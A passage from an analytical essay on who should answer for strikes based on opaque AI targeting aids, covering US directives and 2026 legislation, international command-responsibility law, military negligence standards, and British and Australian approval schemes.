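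The directive's design rule for weapons sounds more demanding, since it calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can explain. But it too requires an explanation only of the technology and the data, and only as appropriate given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. A strict reader could argue that nobody can explain a technology if nobody can explain its individual outputs, and that lethal consequences call for the highest standard. A programme manager could answer that engineers can explain how they built and trained the network. The wording supports the manager's reading at least as well.

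The principle of reliability may constrain the decision aid more. It requires AI to have explicit, well-defined uses, and the Pentagon must test it within those uses throughout its life. A headquarters would have trouble showing that these requirements had been met if it did not know how often a score of 0.9 was right, or if it used a general chat tool to nominate targets. However, the principles do not name an official who must check compliance before a decision aid goes into service, and they set no penalty for ignoring them.

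### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and required annual reviews afterwards. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and follow the memorandum's wider policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers. No updated text appeared to be public by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest version outsiders can read. The department may have missed the deadline or issued an update without releasing it.

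The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. The earlier memorandum had established governance frameworks for AI across the national security agencies that covered more than weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office were to replace it with a new policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The new policy could cover decision aids, which the weapons directive leaves out. Some of the new rules may stay secret because the new memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

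The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents the policy as preserving clear lines of accountability. The accountability clause forbids the use of AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and requires respect for civil liberties, the Constitution and the privacy of American citizens. It then makes commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable for ensuring that these obligations are met". The clause does not mention strikes, targets or civilians abroad, and it does not make anyone accountable for the deaths in the apartment house.

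The memorandum elsewhere requires AI to operate within applicable law and describes an unbroken chain of command and accountability, so commanders keep the duties they already had. But the clause does not add a duty that covers mistaken targets. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls even the civil liberties language "lip service".

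The memorandum also does little to address opacity. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines all four terms by what a system does or what people can make it do. It defines controllability, for instance, as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when necessary. A system could meet all four definitions even if no one could explain its outputs. The White House ordered standard methods for testing and evaluating AI within 120 days, which could eventually supply the missing error rates, although agencies may classify them.

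### What the Senate committee proposed

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. The draft would require by law that covered weapons and AI systems let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take over manually. The bill would also bar the use of AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

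The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" came from a U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced on 4 June. In the committee's text, it is mainly a requirement on design and use: systems must *enable* commanders and operators to exercise responsibility. The text does not divide responsibility between the two groups, so an investigator could not use it to decide whether to start with the analyst or the commander.

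Two of the practical provisions could matter more. One would require systems to keep records of target selection data and logic. After the strike on the apartment house, such a record might show that an intercepted call and a social media post repeated the same rumour. The "logic" of a neural network would be harder to record. Engineers could store the exact model version and every input, and reproduce the 0.9, without learning what in the imagery produced it.

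The other provision is a central repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If analysts reported every false nomination they caught, the Pentagon could begin to estimate what share of them they catch, which is the hardest number to find when calculating how many wrongful strikes get through. The repository would still omit errors that nobody discovered. For example, a strike on an apartment building may be recorded as a successful attack on a command post if no one inspects the site afterwards.

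Most of the committee's language follows another U.S. Senate bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, by Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island. As introduced, that bill would extend review from autonomous weapons to "artificial intelligence capabilities". Reviewers would have to verify that the design lets commanders, operators and analysts exercise judgment over the use of force. The mention of analysts suggests that the drafters had decision aids in mind. But the bill's exceptions repeat the directive's exclusion of systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a literal reading would exempt decision aids, as the directive does. The exceptions could also be read more narrowly, because the bill introduces them as categories of autonomous weapon and because applying them to AI capabilities would leave the new review with hardly anything to cover.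 The bill defines "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" but not "artificial intelligence capability", so the Pentagon's lawyers could choose either reading.

The Coons-Reed bill would also use odd criteria to grade decision aids. It assigns autonomous weapons to one of two levels according to the danger to human life if they fail. But an AI capability reaches the higher level if it uses legally protected personal data, or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the capability's mission. A targeting aid whose errors occasionally lead to civilian deaths could therefore be placed in the lower level if those errors don't severely affect the mission, even though the bill's general instruction refers to civilian harm.

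The bill would also require fewer officials to agree. The under secretary for research and engineering alone would verify a system before prototyping, and would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The under secretary for policy would lose the power to block it. Each verification would last three years and extend to substantially similar variants, which might include a retrained model. The bill might therefore subject more systems to a weaker review.

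The authorization bill had apparently not become law by early October 2026. The committee reported it to the full Senate on 15 June. A vote to move towards debating it failed, 50 to 46, on 14 July, and senators were still trying to bring it up on 27 July, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The last step listed for the House bill, on 22 July, normally follows passage. On 6 October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still addressing its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees. The two chambers must agree on a single text, so a final act may not contain the committee's AI provisions.

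### Whether the policy is sound

Defenders of the directive can argue that no fixed rule would suit every weapon. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make missile defence useless, while a rule loose enough for missile defence would be reckless for planned strikes. Just Security concludes that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul. The Senate committee also kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and tried to make it more specific. In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Giovanni Rocco welcomed the draft and singled out its review of AI models and its incident repository as important steps.

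There is also a case for leaving decision aids out. They range from translation software to tools that nominate targets, and developers may update them every few weeks. Three of the busiest officials in the Pentagon could not examine them all carefully, and a review that became a formality would give commanders false confidence. The White House also complains that bureaucracy under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI.

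Critics reply that a flexible standard with no definition leaves the Pentagon to decide for itself whether it has complied. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the Senate bill would prohibit lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so the ban depends on the same flexible phrase. The bill would also make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that these systems work against real adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

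The definitions can also be hard to apply in borderline cases. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific target group, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for the individual tanks, and whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility if the swarm then broke the law of war. Just Security finds it equally unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that propose courses of action. The policy still assesses each weapon by what it can do, although autonomy may come to reside in a network of connected systems.

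Only the last criticism matters for the building. A stricter definition of "appropriate" would improve the control of autonomous weapons but would not cover an aid that the Pentagon does not classify as part of a weapon system. To cover the aid, the policy would have to be based on how people use a system's output. A workable version might reserve senior review for aids that nominate targets for lethal attack and leave translation software to the programme office.

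## The case for the commander who acts on the recommendation

The current rules already let a commander approve the strike on the building, and many military lawyers and ethicists think commanders should have that authority. James Kraska, a law professor at the US Naval War College, argues that AI leaves no gap in accountability, because commanders are directly and individually responsible for every means of warfare they use. They answer to military superiors and civilian leaders, and they face sanctions ranging from political and institutional ones to prosecution under military law. On this view, the commander should answer for the deaths in the apartment house, even if nobody ever explains the 0.9.

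### The argument from command

The US Navy may remove a captain from command if her warship hits another vessel through negligence on the bridge, even if she was asleep at the time. She can delegate the watch to a junior officer, but she remains responsible for what happens during it. Filler (2026) applies the same rule to software in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. In Filler's view, a commander who acts on an AI recommendation without questioning it is in the same position as one who orders artillery fire on an unverified report.

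Nobody can punish or cross-examine software, so it is a worse candidate for responsibility than a junior officer. Governments broadly agree that people must answer for its use. Reed's *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* reports that a UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed accountability as a guiding principle, and Filler cites a Chinese position paper that also keeps responsibility for military AI with humans. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum, refers to an unbroken chain of command and accountability. The Defense Innovation Board, the advisory panel that proposed the Pentagon's AI principles, wrote that commanders would answer for their "voluntary, intentional and informed" use of AI, according to the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. The board assumed that commanders would have the necessary information, which is doubtful when the AI is opaque.

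Supporters also argue that only the commander can compare the risk of striking with the risk of waiting. If the building is a command post, it may be directing shellfire at a friendly battalion. A test engineer may know the aid's error rate better than the commander, but doesn't know about the battalion. Filler adds that refusing to use AI can also harm people. A commander who keeps to a familiar method when a more precise but less proven one is available accepts avoidable harm.

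Naming one responsible person should also make everyone below that person more careful. A commander who expects to answer for a bad strike has a reason to ask the analyst for a second source, and an analyst who expects the question has a reason to look for one. Filler fears that without such a person, the people who separately handle the data, the classification and the confidence score will each feel like technicians who decided nothing. This is plausible, but Filler offers no measurements. Fear of blame can also lead staff to hide their mistakes, including false nominations, which keeps the headquarters from learning how many there are.

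These arguments better support holding the commander responsible for the strike than giving the commander sole authority to accept the risk. A submarine captain is responsible for the whole boat but may not change its reactor's safety limits. Filler himself holds developers responsible for foreseeable design flaws, operators for how they use the system, and states for the rules, while the commander keeps ultimate responsibility for authorizing the system's use.

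### What prosecutors must prove

The legal doctrine of command responsibility covers only the crimes of subordinates, though people often use the term loosely for everything a commander answers for. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) factsheet *Command responsibility and failure to act* distinguishes the doctrine from direct responsibility for unlawful orders.

Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the best-known version of the doctrine. Against a military commander, prosecutors have to prove that:

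- Forces under the commander's effective control or authority committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
- The commander knew, or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
- The commander did not do everything necessary and reasonable that he or she could have done to prevent or stop the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
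- The crime was a result of the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent and punish crimes, whatever the person's formal rank. The last requirement, a causal link between the superior's failure and the crime, is stricter than the law that the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied. A ruling reproduced by the Case Matrix Network shows that the tribunal's judges required no such link.

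Civilian superiors are harder to convict than military commanders. Under Article 28, they must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and the crimes must have concerned activities within their effective responsibility and control. So a civilian programme manager who should have noticed a problem but didn't would probably avoid liability, even in a case where a colonel might be held liable.

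Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, has a slightly different test of knowledge. Under *Article 86* (ICRC, 1977), superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or going to commit a breach, and they did not take all feasible measures to stop it. The phrase "had information" suggests that warning signs must already have reached the commander, whereas "should have known" can cover a commander who never asked. The gap may be small in practice, since the ICRC warns that superiors who fail to keep themselves informed can also be liable. The duties behind this liability are in Article 87, which requires commanders to prevent breaches, punish or report those that occur, and make sure their forces know the law, as The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders*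 explains.

Britain and Australia are parties to both treaties. The United States and Israel are parties to neither, but the ICRC regards command responsibility as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the treaties.

### Yamashita, Bemba and what a commander must know and do

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita. Yamashita commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines, where his troops killed tens of thousands of civilians while American attacks were cutting his communications. The charge was that he had failed to control his troops, not that he had ordered the killings or even known of them. An American military commission sentenced him to death, and in 1946 the US Supreme Court upheld the commission's authority by six votes to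 two. The majority held that the law of war requires a commander to take measures within his power and appropriate in the circumstances to control his troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that the United States had wrecked Yamashita's ability to command and was now punishing him for the result.

Lawyers still disagree about whether the case allowed a commander to be convicted without knowing of the crimes. The commission stressed how widespread the crimes were, so it may have inferred that he must have known. Later courts moved away from the harsher reading. According to the ICRC, judges may infer knowledge from circumstances but may not presume it. The ICRC also says command responsibility is not strict liability, so a commander is not guilty simply because a subordinate committed a crime.

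The ICC case against Jean-Pierre Bemba concerned the measures a commander must take. Bemba led a Congolese militia, the MLC, whose soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The ICC's appeal judgment (2018) lists his responses to the allegations: an inquiry, a visit to the country, a speech to the troops, a court martial of a lieutenant and others for pillaging, two further fact-finding missions, and letters to the United Nations and a human rights group. The trial judges dismissed these measures as limited in "mandate, execution, and/or results" and convicted him in 2016. Two years later, the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

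The majority found that the trial judges had convicted Bemba of some acts outside the charges and had misjudged what he could reasonably have done as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country (ICC, 2018). Global Military Justice Reform's *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018) reproduces a passage in which the majority also held that a commander's measures are not at fault merely because others carried them out badly. One contributor to the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* complained that this set the bar "quite low", since the treaty requires "all" necessary and reasonable measures. Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* found the reasoning about remote command inadequate. The acquittal did not change the test of knowledge, because the trial judges had found that Bemba actually knew of the crimes.

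The Bemba ruling on badly executed measures helps a commander who relies on targeting software more than the ruling on remote commanders does. A headquarters that selects targets on a screen is usually far from them, but Bemba's difficulty was investigating crimes in another country, and a commander who doubts the software can often stop using it the same day. A commander who ordered an honest audit of the software would have a good answer to a prosecutor even if the auditors did it poorly.

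### Why the doctrine fits an AI aid poorly

The commander in the example probably could not be charged with command responsibility for the strike, because no subordinate committed a crime. The aid produced a false score, but software has no intentions. *War Torts*, an article on harm from autonomous weapons, argues that if a war crime requires a wilful act, such systems cannot commit one. The analyst was a human subordinate but, like the aircrew, honestly believed the building was a command post. Under the Rome Statute, an honest mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. Without a crime by a subordinate, the commander has nothing to prevent, repress or punish under Article 28.

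The result changes if the analyst saw a report of children at the windows, realized that the building was a home, and left the report out so that the strike would go ahead. A subordinate has then committed a crime, and prosecutors can ask whether the commander knew or should have known about it, and what the commander did on finding out. But the opacity of the aid hardly matters here, because a person hid the evidence.

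*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes that courts adapt the doctrine of command responsibility by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates". Instead of training troops, the commander would have to make sure that the system is well designed, tested and corrected. The duty to intervene would require real-time monitoring and a way to override the system. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the software, since punishing software is pointless. Commanders would also have to seek out information reasonably available to them, and could not accept recommendations blindly.

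This proposal is attractive because it would apply a lower standard of fault to a false nomination. War crimes normally require intent or knowledge, but commanders can be liable for what they should have known. The proposal faces a serious legal difficulty, however, because the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and forbids them to extend definitions by analogy, and "digital subordinate" is an analogy. A judge would have to hold either that software can commit a crime without intent or that command responsibility no longer requires a crime. Either change seems more like a job for legislators. Jenks and Roff (2022) also conclude in *AI Enabled Weapons* that the present theory of command responsibility will need to shift.

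Scharf and Bazzy concede that the "should have known" standard is hard to apply when nobody can see how the system works. They would also extend the status of commander to developers, procurement officers and operators. That undercuts one of the main reasons for choosing the commander, which was to hold a single person accountable.

### Responsibility for the commander's own decision

Direct responsibility fits more naturally, because the commander personally approved the strike. The main duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that minimize harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Under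 Article 52, attackers who doubt whether a house or another normally civilian building is serving a military purpose must presume that it is not. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has contained a similar presumption since it was revised in July 2023. The treaty does not express doubt as a percentage, so a score of 0.9 would not settle the matter even if testing had shown that such scores were right nine times in ten.

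In the example, the analyst found nothing in the imagery to contradict the nomination. That is weak verification if the imagery would have looked the same had the nomination been wrong. Whether the commander had to do more depends on what further checks were possible. If a drone was free to watch the building overnight and nothing suggested that the enemy staff was about to leave, the commander probably breached the duty by not waiting. But there was probably no breach if the staff was directing fire on the battalion from the building and the next drone was three hours away.

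Courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. The rule comes from the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed Soviet troops were pursuing him. They weren't, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as it appeared to him, that the decision was justified. Likewise, what rescuers found in the rubble of the apartment house cannot be evidence that the commander should have known. But the information "reasonably available" to a commander includes what he could have learned by asking.

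Decision aids complicate the rule because they supply much of the information. Geairon (2026) writes on the ICRC's law and policy blog that such aids structure what decision-makers "are able to foresee, compare and justify". If the aid gives the building a score of 0.9 and shows no score for the house next door, the commander sees one target and no alternatives. A court that looks only at what was on the screen would then be relying on the aid's account of the situation to judge the commander.

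### The dispute over recklessness

A failure to take precautions breaks the law of war and can make the state responsible, but it is not automatically a crime. A prosecutor has to prove a guilty state of mind as well, and lawyers disagree about how guilty it must be. For the commander in the example, the likely results are these:

| What the commander thought | War crime? | Dereliction of duty in US military law? |
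|---|---|---|
| "This is an apartment house with no military use." | Yes | Yes |
| "This could well be an apartment house, but I'll take the chance." | Disputed | Probably |
| "The aid is sometimes wrong, but I'm satisfied that it's right this time." | Probably not | Only if the checks were careless |
| The commander never considered that the aid might be wrong. | Probably not | Probably |

The dispute is about the second row. Under Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. In the 2003 case of General Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not mere negligence. The Rome Statute refers instead to "intentionally directing attacks" at civilians. Scharf and Bazzy note that lawyers typically consider recklessness insufficient for many international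 crimes. If it is insufficient here, a commander who thought it fairly likely that families were inside, but attacked in the hope that they were not, would not have committed this crime.

Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute, has examined whether a broader reading would close the gap. Under this reading, *dolus eventualis* would be enough, meaning that the attacker foresees that the victims may be civilians, accepts that outcome and goes ahead. The reading is appealing because knowingly risking civilian lives is worse than making a mistake. But Bo finds that even this standard would often not be met when humans and machines select targets together, according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. The attacker must have perceived the risk, and working with the machine changes what people perceive. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual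 Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) raises the same issue with an autonomous weapon that heads for a bus full of civilians. Its operator may have seen the danger and let the weapon continue, or may never have noticed the danger.

A recklessness standard could also give commanders a reason not to learn a system's error rate, unless the law penalizes failing to ask. If a commander signs a formal risk acceptance acknowledging that one nomination in ten is false, prosecutors can use it as evidence that he knew of the danger. A commander who never asked about the error rate can truthfully say that the danger didn't occur to him. The form also gives the commander who signed it some protection, because recklessness means taking an unjustified risk and the form could record the checks and the military need.

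The number of strikes also matters. With the invented figures used earlier, one nomination in 200 is a building full of civilians. A commander who approves a single unchecked nomination will probably not hit such a building, but one who orders a staff to strike 1,000 nominations without checks should expect to hit about five, and has less than a 1 percent chance of hitting none. A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew the attacks would kill civilians "in the ordinary course of events", which the Rome Statute treats as a form of intent. The defence would reply that armies also know a long artillery campaign will kill some civilians by mistake, and that nobody calls every such campaign an intentional attack on them. There is no clear authority on how to apply the test to a stream of AI nominations. The problem is realistic, since journalists' reports, which Scharf and Bazzy summarize,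 describe Israeli forces adopting Lavender widely once its accuracy had reached about 90 percent.

Some scholars think these gaps are not unique to AI. Kevin Jon Heller compares the targeting mistakes that human soldiers make with those that autonomous weapons would make. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, disputes that such gaps are inevitable. Heller's comparison has some force in the case of the apartment house, because a war crime conviction would have been just as unlikely if the analyst had misread the photographs without software. AI does, however, add volume and a source of error that the people involved cannot examine.

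### Dereliction of duty

US military law sets a much lower bar. The Uniform Code of Military Justice has no separate offence of command responsibility, but Article 92 makes dereliction of duty a crime. Under the *Manual for Courts-Martial*, prosecutors must prove that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known about it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully, through neglect or through "culpable inefficiency" (inefficiency without a reasonable excuse). Ordinary negligence is enough. The commander's honest belief that the building was a command post would be no defence if a reasonably careful officer would have checked further. If the dereliction causes a death, the maximum confinement is 18 months for neglect and two years for wilful dereliction.

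The duty may be the hardest element to prove. It can come from a treaty, a regulation, an order, a unit's standing procedures or the custom of the service. If the headquarters required independent confirmation of every AI nomination, a commander who skipped that step would have little defense. Without such a rule, prosecutors would have to rely on the general duty to take precautions and argue about what it required that night. So the people who write the procedures for an aid largely decide whether its users can be found negligent. Superiors can also reprimand or remove a commander without a trial.

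### When relying on an unexplained score is unreasonable

All of these tests depend on what a reasonable commander would do with a score that nobody can explain. *Controlling Command*, an essay from the National Defense University, makes clear, explainable reasoning a condition for approving a system for combat. Applied strictly, that condition would rule out the aid, along with much of what commanders already rely on, such as an experienced sergeant's feeling that something is wrong on a street.

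Filler's standard is more workable, though he states it in more than one way. He writes that commanders must understand "how and why" a system produces its recommendation, which nobody could do for the 0.9. But the knowledge he then lists is about the system in general: the limits of its training data, its blind spots, how it fails, and the conditions in which it is reliable. He writes that a commander who cannot explain those conditions "has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it". An opaque aid can pass this test if somebody has measured its performance in similar conditions and told the commander the results.

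In the example, the commander apparently had no such results, so acting on the 0.9 score with only ambiguous imagery to support it was hard to defend, unless delay would have done great harm. Acting would have been easier to defend if the aid had a good record against this enemy in this kind of city, and if an intercepted call that the aid had not used also placed the enemy staff in the building. The commander does not need to know why the aid gave a score of 0.9 if other evidence shows that the building is a command post.

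What a commander learns along the way should also affect how they treat later recommendations. If analysts have already caught three false nominations in the same district that week, the next one from there deserves more suspicion, and a commander who treats it like any other has ignored a warning. Article 86 is about subordinates' crimes, but its wording about information that should have enabled a superior to draw a conclusion describes this situation well.

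### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to holding the commander solely responsible is that the commander may take the blame for something nobody could have checked. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technical system, despite having limited control over it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where accounts that blamed the operators drew attention away from confusing instruments and poor design.

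The commander in the example fits the pattern fairly well. Others chose the training data, set the threshold, decided how much testing to pay for, and designed a screen that showed a number without its sources. None of them will be present when investigators ask who approved the strike. Filler also sees this danger, and writes of commanders who become "liability-bearing bottlenecks", operators who cannot in practice intervene, and senior leaders who plead ignorance while the people below them are held accountable. He would hold leaders at every level accountable for what they had the authority to decide. This is fairer, but it also means that a commander who signs cannot take on responsibility for everyone else's decisions.

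Supporters reply that commanders have always answered for decisions based on information they could not verify. A commander may act on a report from a spy whom the intelligence service will not name, or send a convoy over a bridge because an engineer says it will hold. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* observes that militaries often hold command authority responsible for an action, whether a human, a machine or a mixed team carried it out. Filler adds that human judgment under stress is also opaque, and that an AI system may leave a better record of what went into a recommendation than a tired staff officer would.

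The comparison with human experts is a good reply to anyone who thinks opacity alone excuses the commander, but it is weaker than it looks. A commander can ask the engineer what would make the bridge fail, notice hesitation, and ask a second engineer. Western intelligence reports commonly grade the reliability of the source separately from the credibility of the information, so the commander has some indication of even an anonymous spy's track record. The engineer and the spy's handler can also lose their jobs for carelessness. The 0.9 came with no such grade, the commander had nobody to question about it, and the same fault may affect hundreds of other nominations at once.

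Some of these differences can be fixed. The armed forces could publish the aid's record for each type of target, show its sources, and make a technical officer who knows its faults available to the headquarters. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) call human judgment "active, visible, and attributable" when AI only makes recommendations, but warn that a system which filters and ranks the options narrows that judgment before the human begins. If commanders can see what the aid left out, more of the decision is theirs, and they can be held responsible for more of it.

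The commander also has to be free to refuse the nomination. Scharf and Bazzy quote press reports in which an Israeli intelligence officer described constant pressure to "bring us more targets". To refuse under that kind of pressure, with no spare drone and a superior who counts the day's strikes, a commander has to defend a doubt about software whose workings neither of them can describe.

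## The case for a more senior authority

The superior who counts the day's strikes can take the aid out of use everywhere, which the commander cannot do. US forces already refer a strike to a higher authority when planners expect it to kill many civilians, and supporters of a more senior authority would do the same when an AI recommendation is opaque. Strikes with high casualty estimates are referred because the stakes are too large for a colonel to accept alone, and a colonel given an unexplained score may be unable to tell how large the risk is.

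A general could not explain the aid's output of 0.9 either, so the case for a more senior authority rests on what a senior position allows. A campaign headquarters or a ministry can receive reports from every unit that uses the aid, while a brigade sees only its own. Someone who decides before the campaign can refuse the aid, or delay it for another month of testing, while no battalion is under fire. Ministers also answer to a legislature, which can question them about a pattern of wrong strikes as well as a single one.

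### How small risks add up

Suppose that 1 percent of the nominations commanders approve are wrong, even after analysts have checked them. Fifty commanders approve 20 nominations each. Each can expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong strikes and, if the errors are independent, has about an 82 percent chance of making none (0.99 to the power of 20). About 41 of the fifty will therefore finish with a clean record and no reason to doubt the aid. But between them they have approved 1,000 nominations:

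1,000 × 0.01 = 10 expected wrong strikes

If each of 1,000 strikes had an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 1 in 23,000. At the pace the Pentagon reported for the Iran campaign, 1,000 strikes take about three days. The 1 percent is invented, but over that campaign's 13,000 targets it would mean about 130 wrong strikes.

If the errors share a cause, the expected number of wrong strikes stays the same, but the range of possible outcomes widens. Suppose an update might make the model misread apartment blocks with many rooftop antennas. The campaign could then have a 90 percent chance of no wrong strikes and a 10 percent chance of 100, which still averages ten. Five commanders might each catch one such false nomination and attribute it to chance. Someone who saw all five reports could suspect a common fault and stop the aid from nominating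 apartment blocks until engineers had fixed the fault.

The total number of errors matters because it changes which precautions are worthwhile. It does not by itself show that the risk was too high. If each strike was worth a 1 percent risk of error, then 1,000 strikes were worth ten errors, because the military gains add up too. But suppose a month of retraining on local imagery would halve the error rate. On average, that would prevent a tenth of a wrong strike for one commander and five wrong strikes across the campaign. No brigade would wait a month for so small a reduction in its own errors, and no brigade could order the retraining anyway.

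The number of strikes is also a choice. Suppose that staff working without the aid could prepare only 200 strikes in the same period and picked the wrong building 2 percent of the time, which would mean four wrong strikes. The aid halves the error rate to 1 percent but raises the number of strikes to 1,000, so ten are wrong. Deciding whether 800 more strikes are worth six more wrong ones requires a view of the whole campaign, which a commander who approves 20 of them does not have.

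The US Army's risk manual gives this argument some support. Under its benchmarks, a commander who knew that one approved strike in 100 was wrong, and that such errors could kill families, would have to rate the risk as extremely high and probably refer it upwards. But a commander who considers one building at a time and never hears which strikes were wrong doesn't have that figure, and neither does a ministry that receives only the number of targets struck. Only the person who authorizes the programme of use is in a position to see the overall figure, and somebody would still have to collect it.

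### Britain's approval ladder

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, ties opacity to the level of approval. It cites AI's "potential for unpredictable and opaque behaviour" as a reason to weigh AI against existing technology. If a component's risk is major or worse, officials should record why they chose AI and agree the reasons at the appropriate level. The directive covers software that recognizes objects in surveillance imagery and tools that develop courses of action. It would therefore cover the aid that scored the building, though the US directive on autonomy probably does not.

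Project teams must give each use of AI an ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood of harm with its impact. They have to consider civilians and the targets of military action as well as their own personnel. The rating determines who approves:

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers by exception |
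| Major | Defence-wide bodies, such as the committees that approve requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other organisation responsible, which may delegate further |

A cheap software project can therefore reach a minister even though its budget alone would never have taken it there.

The ministry's oversight continues after approval. Each service and major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. When a system moves from its developers to its users, the receiving officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. Executive boards send the second permanent under-secretary an annual statement of ethical assurance. If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, its users must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it.

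JSP 936 says that it may be impossible to explain how a system reached an individual decision, but that testing can still establish the overall level of risk, which officials can use to judge whether the system is worth having. The under-secretary would therefore be accepting a risk whose overall level had been measured, without knowing why the system gave any particular building a score of 0.9.

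One weakness of the ladder is how teams choose the rung. They base the choice on residual risk, which they rate assuming that the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". For the aid in the example, the main safeguard is an analyst looking at imagery. A team that assumes the analyst catches nearly every error might lower the rating from severe to moderate, which would keep the decision within the service. That assumption may be a guess, yet it could determine whether a minister hears about the aid.

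The directive's cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reported that organisations manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level" and that novel, contentious or higher-risk uses "may" need very senior or ministerial approval. It does not report how many systems reached a minister. It also explains that the Responsible AI Senior Officers make sure the procedures exist, but do not certify systems or direct their use in operations.

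Approval from above also does not relieve the commander of responsibility. *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, a British training case, describes a commander who launches a strike on an AI recommendation based on flawed data about civilian movements. It divides responsibility among the developer, the military organisation and the commander, but concludes that commanders must remain "ultimately accountable for their actions". Under this arrangement, a minister could accept the risk of fielding the AI system while the commander remained accountable for the strike.

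### Australia's Accountable Officer

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) require an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, to be specifically accountable for the "actions, outcomes and decisions" of AI-enabled functions. That officer must document and accept the technology's risks, limitations and controls, choose how humans will supervise it, and make sure users have suitable training.

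The post passes to a new officer as a system moves from acquisition into service. The outgoing officer must explain the risks to the incoming one, and they must document the transfer. Accountable Officers can delegate authority down the chain of command, but they remain accountable. Everyone else stays accountable for their own contribution, so a developer who mislabelled the training images is still accountable for that error after an officer accepts the system.

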